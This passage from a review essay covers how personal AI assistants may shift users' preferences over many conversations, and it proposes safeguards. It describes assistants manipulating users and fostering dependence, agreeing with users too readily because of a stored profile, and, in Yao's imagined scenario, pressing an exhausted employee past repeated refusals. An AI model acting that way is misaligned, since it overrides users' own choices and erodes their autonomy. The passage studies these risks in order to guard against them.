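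The study mostly measured the potential for harm. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not compare a user's values before and after. They did find some users who sent a message the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Asking for help with a message is not a problem in itself, and Sharma and colleagues stress that people can defer to others without losing touch with their own values.

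Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed. The ratings are still a reason for developers to be careful about training an agent on immediate approval, since a user may be grateful for a ready-made answer at first and later wish she had thought the question through herself.

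### Alignment drift

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests how an assistant's influence could grow over months. An assistant reads the literal meaning of a message and also uses the context to infer what the user really wants. Its replies contain these inferences and stay in the conversation, so later inferences build on them. Over time, the assistant relies more on its own earlier guesses and less on what the user has just said. The user may not notice, because the assistant also seems to understand them better.

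Yao illustrates this with an exhausted employee who has to finish a report by morning. The assistant knows how much the job matters to the employee, so it treats the employee's refusals to continue as requests for an easier way to finish. It finally points out that the employee is still there, arguing with it. The employee gives in, completes the report and trusts the assistant more afterwards.

Yao's account is a conjecture. The scene is imaginary, and Yao presents no measurements of drift in real conversations. Yao also assumes that the assistant selects whatever reply will keep the user talking, which may be true of only some products. A simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which even a perfectly rational user could gradually come to believe something false, gives the account some support. But that simulation was about beliefs, and does not show that assistants increasingly override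 their users' requests.

In the experiments on memory, assistants with a profile agreed with users more, whereas Yao's assistant keeps pressing a user who has said no. Both could happen if an assistant follows its stored profile of a person even when the person disagrees with it. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same refusal with no history, a short history and a long one, and checking whether it becomes less likely to accept the refusal as the history grows.

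Mitchell and colleagues point out that most research on chatbot manipulation has looked only within single sessions. Persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect, so the lack of evidence for drift gives little reason to believe or doubt that it occurs.

### Ways to limit the influence

One safeguard is to ask the user before storing a change. If the agent asks "Do you still want to swim on Tuesdays?" before it drops the reminder, a wrong guess never enters the loop. Timing matters because, after two months of suggested series, the woman may sincerely say that she prefers quiet evenings, just as the converted Bob would approve of conspiracy theories. From her answer, the agent would learn what she wants now, but not whether the agent had caused the change. The agent should also let her answer before it shows its own guess, as Yun and colleagues suggest.

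Showing the history of the user model would help with changes that have already happened. The woman could see that she asked for swimming reminders in March, that the agent replaced them with television suggestions in June, and that it recorded a preference for television in August. This order would suggest that the agent contributed to the change. The agent would have to record its own actions alongside the user's preferences, but most memory systems store only facts about the user. She would still have to decide which preference was right, but she could take the earlier one into account.

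Some experimental evidence supports exposing users to other options. In Costello and colleagues' study, later corrections reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also made it much less able to promote one. However, most choices about how to spend an evening have no correct answer, so a personal agent would have to offer alternatives instead of corrections. It could suggest going to the pool, seeing a friend and watching the series, without always listing its prediction first.

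An agent could also measure its influence by staying silent on randomly chosen evenings. Suppose that over a year the woman swims on 12 of the 26 Tuesdays when it says nothing, and on 3 of the 26 when it suggests a series. The agent should conclude that its suggestions are keeping her at home, and stop treating the evenings when it made them as evidence of what she wants. This follows Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence as a departure from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The test would work for frequent, harmless choices, but nobody should withhold reminders about medicine to run it.

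An agent that tries to persuade its user can say so. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In one version, participants in the United Kingdom saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation. Disclosure would be useful if, for instance, a relocation company paid the agent to recommend Lisbon, but it would not address a feedback loop that nobody intended.

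Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. If the woman asks whether chest pain after swimming is normal, the agent can answer without the information that she dislikes fuss, but it may need her age and medical history. A designer would therefore have to separate facts that affect the answer from those that only affect how much she likes it.

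Limits on optimising for engagement target the agent's motive to change its user. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems usually count clicks as reward, which gives them a reason to change users into people who click more. A personal agent rewarded for longer conversations would have a similar reason to make its user dependent on it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to aim for users' long-term well-being instead. That may be hard to enforce because, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) observe in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, companies have growing financial incentives to build commercial influence into conversations.

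Even if a developer removed engagement from the objective, users would still like some conversations that they later regret. The developer could give more weight to ratings collected weeks later, when users have seen the consequences. But by then the agent may have shaped the preferences behind those ratings. It seems safer to ask users both beforehand and afterward, and to have a person review what the agent did in between if the answers differ greatly.
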